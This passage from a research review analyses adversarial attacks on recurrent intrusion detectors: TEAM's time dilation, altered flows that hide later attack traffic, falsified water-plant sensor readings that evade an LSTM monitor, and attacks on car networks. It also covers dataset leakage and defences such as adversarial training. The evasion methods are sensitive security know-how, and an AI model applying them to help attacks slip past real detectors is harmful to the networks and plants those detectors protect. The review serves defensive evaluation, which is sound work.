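TEAM is based on Liu and colleagues' explanation of why older attacks transfer badly. It uses an autoencoder to generate new values for the features that the attack doesn't need and keeps the other features fixed. TEAM then passes the whole window to a recurrent surrogate and adjusts the autoencoder until the surrogate labels the flows normal. Because the surrogate processes the altered flows in order, the autoencoder learns to account for the history and for how altered flows affect one another.

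That leaves the difference between the surrogate's memory and the target's. To reduce it, Liu and colleagues multiply the surrogate's weights on past traffic by a coefficient, a step they call time dilation. For a vanilla RNN, with c as the coefficient, the rule becomes:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + c U hₜ₋₁)

The simplified detector used earlier shows why this could work without an exact match. The target keeps 0.8 of its previous state and raises an alert above 0.5. Suppose the surrogate keeps 0.9. Six altered flows that each score 0.1 bring the surrogate's state to 0.47, just below the threshold, but bring the target's state to only 0.37, so they evade both. In this example, the attacker only needs a surrogate that keeps at least as much of its previous state as the target does.

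Real networks are more complicated. Liu and colleagues apply the coefficient both when training the surrogate and during the attack, so training could cancel it by making U smaller. In one of their figures, the dilated surrogate's weights overlap the target's more closely, so training evidently did not cancel it completely. In an LSTM or a GRU, the coefficient also acts inside the gates. Larger weights make a gate respond more sharply, but this may close the gate as easily as open it, so the network may forget more instead of less. The coefficient also applies to some of the LSTM's weights on the current input. "More weight on the past" is therefore accurate for the vanilla RNN but only roughly accurate for the gated models.

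The table shows how often denial-of-service flows from NSL-KDD evaded each target with and without time dilation.

| Crafted on | Time dilation | Vanilla RNN | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered traffic | – | 22.86% | 23.87% | 21.7% |
| Vanilla RNN | No | 68.59% | 99.85% | 39.48% |
| LSTM | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GRU | No | 72.17% | 100% | 59% |
| Any of the three | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

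The rise from 39.48% to 100% is the study's best evidence that the handling of past traffic affects transfer, because the rest of the attack stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, since changing the scale of some weights also changes how the whole network learns. Liu and colleagues did not test a surrogate with only the weights on current traffic enlarged, which would have shown whether the effect is specific to past traffic.

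Some results without time dilation are also hard to explain by memory. Flows crafted on the vanilla RNN evaded the LSTM almost every time but evaded another vanilla RNN only 68.59% of the time. If the LSTM remembers for longer, it should be harder to evade than the vanilla RNN under the simplified detector.

TEAM keeps much of its advantage over older attacks without time dilation. In that setting, it beat PGD against all three targets when both used the vanilla RNN as a surrogate, and its flows crafted on the LSTM always succeeded. One likely reason is that TEAM, unlike PGD, has few limits on how far it can move the features it changes.

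On CIC-IDS2017, TEAM's success rate exceeded 95% in most pairings of surrogate and target without time dilation, which made a large difference in only a few. For port scans crafted on an LSTM and sent to a vanilla RNN, time dilation raised the success rate from 61% to 96.68%. Shuffling the surrogates' training data should have made the mismatch in memory especially large here, yet most pairings didn't need time dilation to correct for it. Liu and colleagues kept "the better" of the alterations that TEAM produced during training, but didn't explain whether they judged this on the surrogate or on the target. An attacker without access to the target could not have judged the alterations on it.

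### Altered flows that cover for unaltered ones

Liu and colleagues also use what they call a next moment attack, in which altered flows change how the detector classifies later, unaltered ones. They altered the first six flows in each window of eight, left the last two as ordinary attack traffic, and trained TEAM to make the surrogate label all eight normal.

The simplified detector can show the effect if scores below zero count as evidence that traffic is normal. After a quiet history, an attack flow that scores 0.6 raises an alert. If two altered flows that each score −0.2 come first, the state falls to −0.2 and then −0.36. The attack flow then raises it only to 0.8 × (−0.36) + 0.6 = 0.31 and passes. A second attack flow with the same score raises the state to 0.85 and triggers an alert, because the benefit of the altered flows has mostly faded.

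The study's headline figure, a rise of 95.57 percentage points in the miss rate for unaltered flows, comes from one pairing, in which Liu and colleagues crafted distributed floods from CIC-IDS2017 on one GRU and tested them on another. The table compares it with some less favourable cases. Each cell gives the share of unaltered flows that the target labelled normal, first after six unaltered flows and then after six altered ones.

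| Traffic | Crafted on | Target | Seventh flow | Eighth flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed floods, CIC-IDS2017 | GRU | GRU | 0% → 95.57% | 0% → 80.2% |
| Distributed floods, CIC-IDS2017 | GRU | Vanilla RNN | 0.04% → 32.55% | 0.04% → 8.61% |
| Port scans, CIC-IDS2017 | GRU | LSTM | 4.35% → 98.89% | 4.17% → 99.89% |
| Port scans, CIC-IDS2017 | GRU | Vanilla RNN | 2.28% → 2.15% | 1.81% → 2.04% |
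| Denial of service, CIC-IDS2017 | Vanilla RNN | Vanilla RNN | 96.09% → 85.66% | 94.46% → 87.45% |
| Denial of service, NSL-KDD | LSTM | LSTM | 21.78% → 49.78% | 21.24% → 33.47% |
| Probes, NSL-KDD | GRU | LSTM | 25.82% → 4.63% | 26.15% → 20.86% |

The last two flows were the same in both conditions, so only the detector's memory can explain the changes. The distributed floods also show that memory fading. Whichever surrogate Liu and colleagues used, the miss rate fell between the seventh and eighth flows, from 33–42% to 7–19% for the vanilla RNN and from about 95% to about 80% for the GRU. The GRU's smaller drop would be expected if it retains information for longer.

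On NSL-KDD the attack was unreliable. The miss rate for the seventh flow rose in 16 of the 27 combinations of traffic type, surrogate and target, and fell in the other 11. Liu and colleagues found that when probes became easier to catch, the detector had labelled them as denial of service, as it did with IDSGAN's probes. They state that the miss rate more than doubled for both denial of service and probes, but the largest increase for probes was from 25.82% to 42.05%, which is less than double.

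In their tests, Liu and colleagues altered six flows to protect two, although they write that a small number of altered flows can affect most of the traffic in a window. They tested only TEAM with time dilation for this purpose, so it is unknown whether flows altered by PGD or another older method would protect later traffic equally well.

### Why the miss rates disagree

The study gives several miss rates for the same kind of traffic. Most of the small differences arise because the tables count different flows. The next-moment results cover only the seventh and eighth flows in each window, while the main comparison covers attack traffic more generally. For denial of service in NSL-KDD, the vanilla RNN missed 22.86% of the flows in the main comparison and 21.78% of the seventh flows.

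This can't explain the denial-of-service results on CIC-IDS2017. The GRU missed 2.72% of this traffic in the main comparison, but 92.5% of the seventh flows in the window and 94.13% of the eighth. If the main figure covered all eight positions equally, those two alone would have pushed it above 23%. Liu and colleagues attribute the high miss rates to strong links between successive flows, which let even unaltered traffic push the next flow towards the normal label. That effect should also have appeared in the middle of the window.

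A difference in samples is a more likely explanation. The next-moment percentages for this traffic are all multiples of 1/614, which implies a test on 614 windows, while the main figure may come from other or additional traffic. Some of the other samples were much smaller. By the same reasoning, the web attack results come from 36 windows, so a single flow changes the result by almost three percentage points.

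The LSTM's miss rates on NSL-KDD differ between the main comparison and the time dilation test. Besides the gap for probes mentioned earlier, they are 23.74% and 23.87% for denial of service, and 95.76% and 91.97% for the rarer attacks. The vanilla RNN's and the GRU's rates are identical in both tables. Liu and colleagues may have trained a new LSTM for the second test, but TEAM's success rates against the LSTM are the same in both tables to two decimal places, which would be surprising with a new model. An error in one set of miss rates seems at least as likely. The discrepancy makes little difference to the denial-of-service results, where TEAM reached 100%.

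### Detectors that add up their errors

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, attacked an LSTM that monitors a water-treatment plant. The data come from SWaT, a scaled-down plant built for security research. Engineers there recorded seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 attacks, some of which tried to overflow tanks or burst pipes. At each time step, the LSTM forecasts the plant's next readings from the earlier ones. The detector compares the forecast with the actual readings, ignores small errors, and adds up the rest over ten time steps. It raises an alert if the total for any reading passes a threshold.

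To fool a static classifier, an attacker has to move an input across a fixed boundary. A forecasting detector checks each reading against its last forecast and then uses that reading as part of the input for the next forecast, so a false reading also changes what the attacker's later readings have to match.

Suppose a simple detector forecasts that each reading will equal the last one, and the reported water level jumps from 50 to 55. The attacker could report 50 for one more step, which removes the error there. But the next forecast will then be 50, so reporting 55 at that step produces the same error one step later. Repeating 50 indefinitely would evade this detector but not the LSTM. The LSTM forecasts every reading from all the others, so it can detect that a constant water level doesn't fit the flow through the pipes.

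The errors also accumulate, so a small error at every step can trigger an alert when no single error would. The attacker has to keep the total low throughout the attack and across every monitored reading, including the ones they can't falsify. Zizzo and colleagues show how this can make gradient methods unreliable. In one case, following the gradient made detection more likely once they recomputed the forecasts, and moving in the opposite direction worked better. They needed an optimiser that searched for a suitable step size each time.

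Zizzo and colleagues used two methods. The first sends the detector its own forecast as the next reading, so the error on that reading is zero. It requires the model but not the alert threshold or any knowledge of how the plant will behave. It doesn't directly reduce the error on readings that the attacker doesn't control. The second method optimises the false readings over the whole attack. It requires the model, the alert rule and an accurate prediction of the plant's behaviour, apart from random sensor noise. They sometimes used the first method's output as the starting point for the second.

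The table shows results for two detectors. One monitors only continuous readings, such as water levels and flow rates, and the other also monitors the discrete states of pumps and valves. Zizzo and colleagues count 34 attacks instead of 36 because two pairs of attacks ran back to back.

| | Continuous readings | Continuous and discrete |
|---|---|---|
| Readings monitored | 12 | 26 |
| Attacks missed before any false readings | 10 of 34 | 5 of 34 |
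| Attacks missed afterwards | 33 of 34 | 32 of 34 |
| Average number of falsified readings needed | 2.87 | 3.74 |

The number of readings the attacker had to falsify varied widely. Attacks that had set off alerts on fewer than six of the 12 continuous readings needed 1.4 falsified readings on average, and the others needed 5.63. One pair of attacks needed 10 of the 12. Sensor noise that the attacker couldn't predict caused all three failures.

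The optimisation was necessary. Zizzo and colleagues also tried a simpler method, replacing the readings with ones recorded at the same time on an earlier day. When the attacker could falsify any of the 26 readings, this method had to falsify 10.26 on average and failed to hide six attacks. When the attacker could falsify only continuous readings, it hid only two attacks, because old water levels contradicted the current states of the pumps and valves.

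Zizzo and colleagues also trained a second detector with the same design and the same data, in the same order, and tested the same false readings on it. Of the attacks hidden from the first detector, 18 of 23 stayed hidden with continuous readings and 15 of 27 with both kinds. Retraining alone therefore exposed between a fifth and nearly half of them. Liu and colleagues' experiment lacked this kind of control, though the two studies measure success differently. Zizzo and colleagues counted an attack as hidden only if it never triggered an alert.

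Transfer also depended on how far the false readings' error totals fell below the threshold. The optimisation aimed for totals just below it, where a slightly different model could easily raise an alert. Attacks that started from the detector's own forecasts ended further below the threshold, and only two of them failed to transfer when the readings were continuous.

These results depend on the attacker being able to falsify the data the detector receives without changing the data the plant's controllers receive, so that the physical attack can continue. A network intruder rarely has this option, because the detector inspects the attack traffic itself. Zizzo and colleagues cite earlier work by Kravchik and Shabtai, in which the attacker had to use the same data to deceive the detector and carry out the attack. Kravchik and Shabtai found no effective attack on their autoencoder detector, even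 when the attacker had full access to the model and perfect knowledge of the plant's future states.

*Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes attacks on the same kind of detector, a recurrent predictor with accumulated errors, at SWaT and a second testbed. Gradient-based changes of 1% to the sensor readings substantially lowered the detector's accuracy. At SWaT, the reported pump and valve states were also altered to pass a separate checker of physical rules, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions and keeps the best. Both false alarms and missed attacks lower accuracy, so these results are less direct evidence of evasion than a count of missed attacks would be.

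### Forecasting one message at a time

The recurrent predictors in Longari and colleagues' study of car networks also forecast the next message, but they score each message by its own prediction error instead of adding up errors across messages. The attacker alters each message until its error is small enough, then sends it. Because the attacker doesn't account for later messages, hiding one may make later ones harder to hide.

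Two of the predictors, the "short" and "long" LSTMs, are named for their two and four layers, not for the length of their window. The extra layers gave no protection. When the false messages contained random values and the attacker knew the model, the most effective attack reduced the short LSTM's detection rate from 89% to 29% and the long LSTM's from 84% to 24%.

Messages altered to fool one LSTM were less effective against the other, even though both had learned from the same data. The long LSTM caught 53% of those crafted on the short one, and the short LSTM caught 68% of those crafted on the long one. When the messages were crafted on a surrogate with the same number of layers but separate training data, the short LSTM caught 68% and the long one 59%. In this test, changing the design weakened the attack about as much as changing the data.

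Longari and colleagues also used a second dataset, with attacks carried out on a real car. The attacker sent false engine speeds or false gear positions, and both LSTMs caught all of these messages when they were unaltered. Two of the three gradient methods for altering them had no effect. The table shows how many false messages the LSTMs still caught under the third, DeepFool.

| False messages | Detector | Attacker knows the model | Surrogate of the same design, other data |
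|---|---|---|---|
| Engine speed | Short LSTM | 68% | 56% |
| Engine speed | Long LSTM | 75% | 54% |
| Gear position | Short LSTM | 60% | 100% |
| Gear position | Long LSTM | 46% | 100% |

For engine speed, the attacker who used a surrogate did better than the one who knew the model. The gradient method must therefore have missed changes that would have worked, because an attacker who knows the model could also use any change found on a surrogate. For gear position, the surrogate was useless. Longari and colleagues suggest that this dataset is too simple because its signals are almost constant, so it is weaker evidence about real attacks than one would expect, given that the attacks took place on a real car.

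### Inserting and replacing packets

Gradient methods need inputs that can change by small amounts, but a detector may read packets as discrete items. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Attack against LSTM-Based DDoS Intrusion Detection System* that existing methods therefore could not be applied directly to LSTM detectors of distributed floods. The altered traffic must also still work as a flood. Both of their methods insert or replace packets. One uses a genetic algorithm to evolve altered sequences until it finds one that evades the detector. The other estimates which positions in the sequence matter most and uses these estimates to choose where to make each change.

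Both methods have a reported "high success rate" on CIC-IDS2017, but that claim depends heavily on the detectors' miss rate. Replacing packets also has the drawback of removing part of the original flood, which inserting them does not.

Malware researchers also use insertion for the same reason. *An Adversarial Robust Behavior Sequence Anomaly Detection Approach* (2025) explains that attackers usually add harmless actions to a malicious program's behaviour sequence, since deleting or changing its own actions could break the program. Copied normal behaviour is easy to spot, so one group trained a generator to produce normal behaviour and tried to add as little of it as possible.

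Inserted items can help an attacker even if they carry no evidence that the traffic is normal, because each one adds a step in which the detector's state decays. In the simplified detector, two consecutive attack flows that score 0.3 each bring the state to 0.3 and then 0.54, which triggers an alert. With a flow that scores 0 between them, the state goes to 0.3, 0.24 and 0.49, and both attack flows pass. Another user's flow would have the same effect if it scored 0, but the one in the earlier example scored 0.2 and had the opposite effect. An LSTM may learn to keep its evidence through such gaps, in which case neutral packets would help the attacker much less.

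*PLAA*, from 2026, generates the altered traffic one packet at a time using reinforcement learning, which is trial-and-error learning guided by rewards. The reward depends on the detector's verdict and on whether the traffic still does the attacker's job, and it favours choices that improve the result over the whole flow, not only at the next packet. The attack evaded detection 92.78% of the time on average across three datasets. That average combines different detectors, so it doesn't show how well the method works against recurrent ones. Most neural detectors read statistics of the complete flow, so the order in which the attacker generates the packets affects them only by changing those statistics.

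### What the attacker needs to know

The attacks differ most in what they assume about the detector's window and training data.

| Attack | Detector's window | Detector's training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEAM | Rough length, although the tests used the exact length | Half of it | The features the detector reads |
| Zizzo and colleagues | Known | Known | The model and alert rule, a prediction of the plant's behaviour, and control of some readings |
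| Longari and colleagues, with a surrogate | Same length as the surrogate's | All of it, or separate recordings from the same car | Control of one unit in the car |
| *PLAA* | Not needed | Not needed | The detector's response to submitted traffic |

Access to the training data seems to help an attacker less than access to the model itself, judging by Longari and colleagues' averages and Zizzo and colleagues' retrained detector. TEAM is the exception because it reached almost 100% without the target's weights, but it also had more freedom than the others to change its inputs.

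None of the tests with surrogates varied the window length, so TEAM's assumption that a rough length is enough remains untested. A surrogate that reads eight flows can't represent the influence of a flow 20 steps earlier, but a detector with a longer window might still use it. The detector would then process the attacker's altered flows together with earlier flows that were outside the surrogate's window.

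*PLAA* avoids the problem, but only by assuming that the attacker can submit traffic and learn the detector's verdict. A live detector normally reports to the network's operators, not the sender, although a sender may be able to infer a verdict when the network blocks a connection. Repeated attempts could also alert the operators before the attacker has learned enough to succeed. TANTRA needs no verdicts, but Sharon and colleagues tested it only on detectors without recurrence.

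## Do the detectors in these studies really use past traffic?

A detector with LSTM layers still classifies each flow separately if it receives each flow as a one-step sequence. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026), in *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*, found this fault in a published detector that combined convolutional, LSTM and transformer layers. The detector's reported accuracy on CIC-IDS2017 was 99.20%, but its code turned each flow into a one-step sequence before both the LSTM and the transformer. El Mahdaouy and colleagues describe a similar problem with temporal convolutional networks. Most of those built for flow records slide their filters across the features of one flow instead of across successive flows, so they are effectively static classifiers.

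An attack on such a detector provides no evidence about memory, whatever the name of the architecture.

### An LSTM with one time step

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares how well three kinds of model withstand altered traffic. It uses ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of about 1.23 million flows from a network of internet-connected devices, with eleven kinds of attack. One model, a two-layer LSTM, received the 30 features of each flow as a single time step. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that this is not the typical way to use an LSTM.

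Their equations are the standard ones, which include the previous state:

Cₜ = fₜ ⊙ Cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ C̃ₜ

hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(Cₜ)

Here C is the cell state, C̃ is the candidate for new content, and f, i and o are the forget, input and output gates. The sign ⊙ means multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry. At the first step there is no previous state, and PyTorch, the software that Raj and colleagues used, puts zeros in its place by default. The forget gate then has only zeros to multiply, and the two lines reduce to:

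h₁ = o₁ ⊙ tanh(i₁ ⊙ C̃₁)

Everything on the right depends only on the current flow. The sequence ends there, and the LSTM's state starts from zeros again for the next flow, so the LSTM is a static classifier with an unusual internal structure.

The other two models were a random forest and a network that Raj and colleagues call a CNN, although it consists of six fully connected layers with no convolutions. They attacked the two neural networks with full access to each. They could not compute gradients through the random forest, so they tested it on examples crafted on the fully connected network. The table gives the share of all flows, normal and malicious, that each model labelled correctly. The size of the change is in standard deviations of each feature.

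| Attack | Size of change | Fully connected network | LSTM with one time step | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.1% | 99.4% | 99.98% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 95.5% | 85.0% | 26.8% |
| FGSM | 0.05 | 56.1% | 58.3% | 26.6% |
| FGSM | 0.1 | 49.5% | 51.3% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.01 | 85.4% | 68.6% | 26.9% |
| PGD | 0.05 | 45.3% | 49.0% | 26.6% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 28.7% | 29.6% | 28.0% |

Raj and colleagues hypothesized that the LSTM's gates might treat small alterations as noise and filter them out, but their results suggest otherwise. Compared with the fully connected network, the LSTM did worst against the smallest changes, which a noise filter should handle best, and was ahead by one to four points against the larger ones. The forget gate, which the hypothesis relies on, had nothing to filter. The input gate could still have damped some alterations, but the network computes that gate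 from the same features, so an attacker who changes the flow also changes the gate.

The small lead at larger changes doesn't support the hypothesis either, since the two networks also differed in depth, learning rate and the methods used to stabilise training. The study measures how three static classifiers respond to small changes in their inputs, so it can't show whether memory makes a detector harder or easier to fool. It also has no result on transfer to an LSTM, because only the random forest was tested on examples crafted against another model.

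Two of the 30 features are the flow's identifier and its timestamp, and Raj and colleagues split the data at random. If the attacks ran at set times, a model could reach very high accuracy by learning when each one took place, without any information about earlier flows. A random forest that separates attacks by narrow time intervals would also fail if an attack shifted the timestamp slightly. This may partly explain the random forest's collapse, but the study did not test the models without these features.

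Research on car networks shows more clearly what a one-step LSTM cannot do. In *AI-Driven Intrusion Detection Systems (IDS) on the ROAD Dataset*, Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2024) rebuilt a published LSTM detector that reads one message at a time, and questioned whether an LSTM is useful in that set-up. They tested it on ROAD, a set of recordings from a real car. In ROAD's fabrication attacks, the attacker sends a false message right after each genuine one. The masquerade attacks are the same recordings with those genuine messages deleted, so the false messages are identical and only the traffic around them differs.

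For one such pair, the LSTM labelled every fabrication message correctly and every masquerade message incorrectly, and about half of the messages it labelled as fabrication were something else. One would expect this from a model that gives identical messages identical labels, and a random forest had almost the same result. A detector that used the previous message could have told the two attacks apart. Yet the LSTM was almost perfect at separating each kind of attack from normal traffic when it only had to handle one kind at a time, so high accuracy is poor evidence that a detector uses past traffic.

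### Building sequences from a table of flows

Most public datasets are tables with one flow per row, so researchers have to build the sequences themselves. Moczkodan and Ragab sorted the 2.83 million flows of CIC-IDS2017 by time, grouped those with the same addresses, ports and protocol, and slid a window of 20 flows along each group. They gave each window the label of its last flow.

*Beyond Model Scaling* measured how much unrelated traffic ends up in a window without such grouping, on three datasets with windows of 32 flows in order of arrival. On average, the connection with the most flows in a window supplied 19% of them. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a successor to CIC-IDS2017, it supplied 4.9%, or one or two flows. Building each window from a single connection more than doubled the detector's macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over classes so that rare attacks count as much as common ones. But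 this method left out connections with fewer than 32 flows, so part of the gain may come from testing on different traffic.

Grouping by connection also splits up port scans. A scan tries a different port each time, so most of its flows end up in separate groups. Moczkodan and Ragab skipped groups with only one flow, so their detector could hardly learn the pattern that reveals a scan. Grouping by pair of hosts, as Liu and Patras did, keeps a scan's flows together.

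Most groups of flows were short, so Moczkodan and Ragab padded about 73% of the 20-flow windows by repeating the last flow. A 20-step window may therefore contain only two genuine flows. The LSTM's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 with windows of five to 0.74 with ten and 0.78 with 20, which suggests it benefited from a longer history. When they replaced the repeated flows with blanks that the models ignored, the LSTM's macro-F1 fell by only 0.02, while the transformer's fell by 0.24.

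They also report that the LSTM reached 0.85 on windows with no padding, and take this as a sign that it does better on genuine sequences. But the unpadded windows covered nine classes instead of 13, and one of the missing classes was infiltration, which no model could detect. Dropping that class alone would raise the LSTM's average from 0.78 to about 0.84, which would explain most of the rise.

Corsini and colleagues found the period in which each attack took place, kept all normal and malicious flows from that period in order instead of cutting them into short windows, and had the LSTM label each flow in turn. This preserves the order well, but it requires the attack's start and end times, which a live detector doesn't have.

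### Lost order and leaked information

The damage from shuffling depends on when researchers do it. Shuffling the flows before cutting them into windows destroys their order, as with TEAM's surrogates for CIC-IDS2017. Cutting the windows first and then dividing them at random between training and testing preserves the order within each window but leaks information between the two sets.

The leak comes from overlapping windows. *ST-GAT* (2026), which describes a detector that combines graphs with sequences, explains that neighbouring windows of T flows share T − s of them if they start s flows apart. If a random 80% of overlapping windows like those of Maseno and colleagues go into training, about 96% of the test windows have an immediate neighbour in the training set. *ST-GAT* avoids shared flows by using windows that don't overlap, but successive windows from one flood can still be nearly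 identical, so a random split may put close copies in both the training and test sets.

Random splits favour models that read past inputs. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) compared a network that reads one short stretch of power-grid data with a similar network that also reads the four stretches before it. With shuffled data, the network that read more history had a macro-F1 of 0.99 and the other 0.91. When the test data always came later than the training data, they scored 0.87 and 0.86. The paper attributes the drop to changes in the data over time, though leakage probably accounts for part of it. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, reports that random splits inflate scores more when the window is longer.

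Random splits can also make a detector look harder to attack. Zaro retrained the flow classifiers on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and repeated the attacks. Under the most damaging attack, the convolutional network caught 80.3% of the altered attack flows, compared with 90.9% after a random split. The random forest and XGBoost each lost less than two points. None of these models has memory, but random splits could inflate the results of recurrent detectors in the same way.

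Normalisation, which rescales the features to similar ranges, can also leak information from the test period into the training data. Suppose the largest flow in the training period has 1,000 bytes and the largest in the test period, part of a flood, has 100,000. If researchers compute the scale from the training data, the training values run from 0 to 1. If they compute it from the whole dataset, the training values run only from 0 to 0.01, so they depend on traffic that has not happened yet. The choice also affects how large an attack is in bytes, since a change of 0.01 is 10 bytes on the first scale and 1,000 bytes on the second.

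El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend computing the normalisation scale from the training data only. They cite Corsini and colleagues as evidence that global normalisation and random splits do harm, but that study avoided random splits and did not measure their effect. *ST-GAT* cites a more direct test by Bouke and Abdullah, who found that processing the data before splitting it gave six static classifiers higher but unreliable accuracy.

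Splitting strictly by time isn't always practical. The attacks in CIC-IDS2017 followed a daily schedule, so when Moczkodan and Ragab reserved the last 20% of the traffic for testing, the test set contained only two of their 13 classes. They got more useful results by keeping all windows from one group of flows on the same side of the split. The LSTM's macro-F1 fell only from 0.78 to 0.75, but the share of botnet windows it identified fell from 80% to 22%. They changed the padding at the same time, which may explain part of the drop in botnet detection. The random forest, which read only the last flow of each window, identified about as many botnet windows as before.

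### Static models on the same data

Comparing a recurrent detector with a static model trained and tested on the same traffic shows how much the detector gains from history. In Moczkodan and Ragab's random split, the random forest reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 and the LSTM reached 0.78. When the groups were kept apart, the random forest scored slightly higher than the LSTM.

Corsini and colleagues trained their LSTM and a static network on the first 70% of most attack periods and tested both on the rest. On CTU13, the botnet dataset, the LSTM had a better F1 score because it raised fewer false alarms. It missed 3,574 of the 101,261 attack flows, while the static network missed 1,947, so unmodified attacks got past the LSTM more often.

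They also combined the two models, raising an alert if either one flagged a flow. The combination missed only 597 flows, so the two models often missed different ones. Corsini and colleagues conclude that the LSTM had learned different patterns. That is probably true, but two static networks of different designs would also make different mistakes. Running the LSTM on the same flows in a scrambled order would have tested more directly whether it used the sequence.

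Venturi, Zanasi and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Network Intrusion Detection Systems based on Sequential Machine Learning*, came close to that test. They simulated delays in malicious traffic, which rearranged the flows that a botnet detector read, and the detector withstood this very well. We can't tell from this result alone whether the detector is robust to changes in order or hardly uses order at all. It was sensitive to order in training, though, because its performance dropped drastically when they added normal flows at the end of the training data, even when these made up only 1%.

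### A checklist for claims about recurrent detectors

Five questions settle most of what a reader needs to know about a claim that a recurrent detector resists or succumbs to an attack.

- How many time steps does the detector read? With one step it is static. With more, it matters how many hold genuine traffic and how many are padding.
- What is a time step? It may be a packet, a flow or a message. If the sequence runs across the features of a single flow, it contains no earlier flows.
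- Did the order survive? The researchers should have sorted the traffic by time, grouped related flows and kept overlapping windows out of opposite sides of the split.
- Does the state reset between windows? If it does, nothing older than the window can affect the verdict, and each window gives the attacker a quiet history at no cost. If the detector carries its state forward, as some live systems do for each host until the record expires, a test on isolated windows may overstate the attacker's success.
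- Did the researchers run the same attack on a static model, with the same data and the same limits? Without that comparison, they can't attribute a failed attack to memory.

The table applies four of these questions to the main attack studies.

| Study | Time step | Steps read together | Order of the traffic | Same attack on a static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartl and colleagues | Packet | All packets of the flow so far | Kept | No |
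| Maseno and colleagues | Flow | 5 | Kept within windows, which they then split at random | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Flow | 8 | Doubtful for NSL-KDD, shuffled for the CIC-IDS2017 surrogates | No |
| Longari and colleagues, predictors | Car message | 39 | Kept | Yes |
| Raj and colleagues | Flow | 1 | No sequence | Yes |

The entry for NSL-KDD is doubtful because the dataset's creators removed the redundant records from the original data. Consecutive records in the file may therefore not have been consecutive on the network, and without timestamps the order cannot be restored. The removed records also formed the long runs that Staudemeyer thought an LSTM could connect. Corsini and colleagues excluded studies that used only NSL-KDD from their review because they considered the dataset outdated. Transfer was weakest on this dataset, but it is unclear how much real history Liu and colleagues'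 detectors had to remember in it.

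## Which defences have been tested on recurrent detectors?

Researchers have tested several defences on recurrent models, but hardly any on a detector whose memory spans several flows. Hartl and colleagues made their packet-reading LSTM much harder to fool by retraining it on altered flows. In malware detection, however, most defences failed once the attacker knew about them. A larger study of intrusion detectors included a network with LSTM layers, but that network reads one flow at a time.

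### A score for robustness

Accuracy on unaltered traffic doesn't show how much an attacker would have to change a flow to get it past the detector. The packet-reading LSTM was very accurate on CIC-IDS2017, yet the attacks could disguise most of the attack flows. Hartl and colleagues therefore proposed the Adversarial Robustness Score (ARS). They attack every malicious flow and record the distance d between the original and the closest altered version that evades the detector. A flow that they can't disguise has an infinite distance. The score is the average distance for the half of the flows that need the least change:

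ARS = (1/⌈N/2⌉) · Σ d, summed over the ⌈N/2⌉ smallest distances

N is the number of flows, and the brackets round N/2 up. If the attack can disguise fewer than half of the flows, the score is infinite.

Suppose two detectors each catch all of ten unaltered attack flows. The five flows that can evade the first detector most easily need changes of size 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, so its score is 2. For the second detector, the five easiest need changes of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, so its score is 20. Both are equally accurate on the unaltered flows, but the second is much harder to fool.

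A detector with an infinite score can still miss attacks. The LSTM has an infinite score for port scans through a firewall because it always caught at least 66% of them, but up to a third may have evaded it. Hartl and colleagues admit that the cut-off at half is arbitrary. The score also depends on the attack they use to compute it, a version of Carlini and Wagner's method. A better attack would find smaller changes, so the true score can only be lower.

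### Removing the features an attacker can change

The simplest defence is to train the detector without the features an attacker can alter. Hartl and colleagues trained two versions of the LSTM this way, leaving out packet length and timing, the only two features their attacker could change. One version lacked them for all packets, and the other lacked them only for packets travelling from attacker to victim. Both versions resisted the attacks completely, except that botnets could still evade the second because they control both ends of the connection.

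Accuracy per flow on CIC-IDS2017 fell only from 99.7% to 99.3%. Accuracy per packet fell from 99.1% to 98% when the length and timing features were removed in one direction, and to 96.7% when they were removed in both, which more than tripled the error rate. Hartl and colleagues infer that these features matter most in the first packets of a flow. Removing them therefore weakens early detection, the LSTM's main advantage over a static classifier of whole flows.

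Even the small drop in per-flow accuracy could hide a serious loss, because the eight rarest attack types make up only about 0.4% of the flows in the dataset. A detector that started missing all of them would lose about as much accuracy as this one did.

The resistance also follows directly from the rules of the experiment, which let an attacker change only two features, because the defence removes both. The LSTM still reads the order and direction of the packets. Attacks that insert packets, like those of Huang and colleagues, would change that order, but Hartl and colleagues did not test any.

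### Retraining on altered traffic

Adversarial training adds altered inputs with their correct labels to the training data. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a formula with two opposing parts:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

As in the FGSM formula, J is the error, θ the weights, x the input and y its correct label. The inner part searches the allowed set S for the change δ that raises the error most. The outer part adjusts the weights to make that worst error small.

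Hartl and colleagues added one altered copy of each attack flow, labelled as an attack, and alternated between retraining the LSTM and recomputing the alterations against it. The published curves show the robustness score rising for five attack categories in UNSW-NB15. On both datasets, after a few epochs (passes through the training data), the attack could no longer disguise a significant number of flows in most categories. After 50 epochs, accuracy was almost unchanged, and the LSTM caught more attacks, but a slightly larger share of its alerts were false.

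Adversarial training has the strongest result for a defence on a recurrent intrusion detector, because the attacker had full access to the retrained model. However, the test used the same attack as the training. A gradient method can also fail when changes that would evade the detector still exist, as may have happened with the autoencoder that Longari and colleagues attacked.

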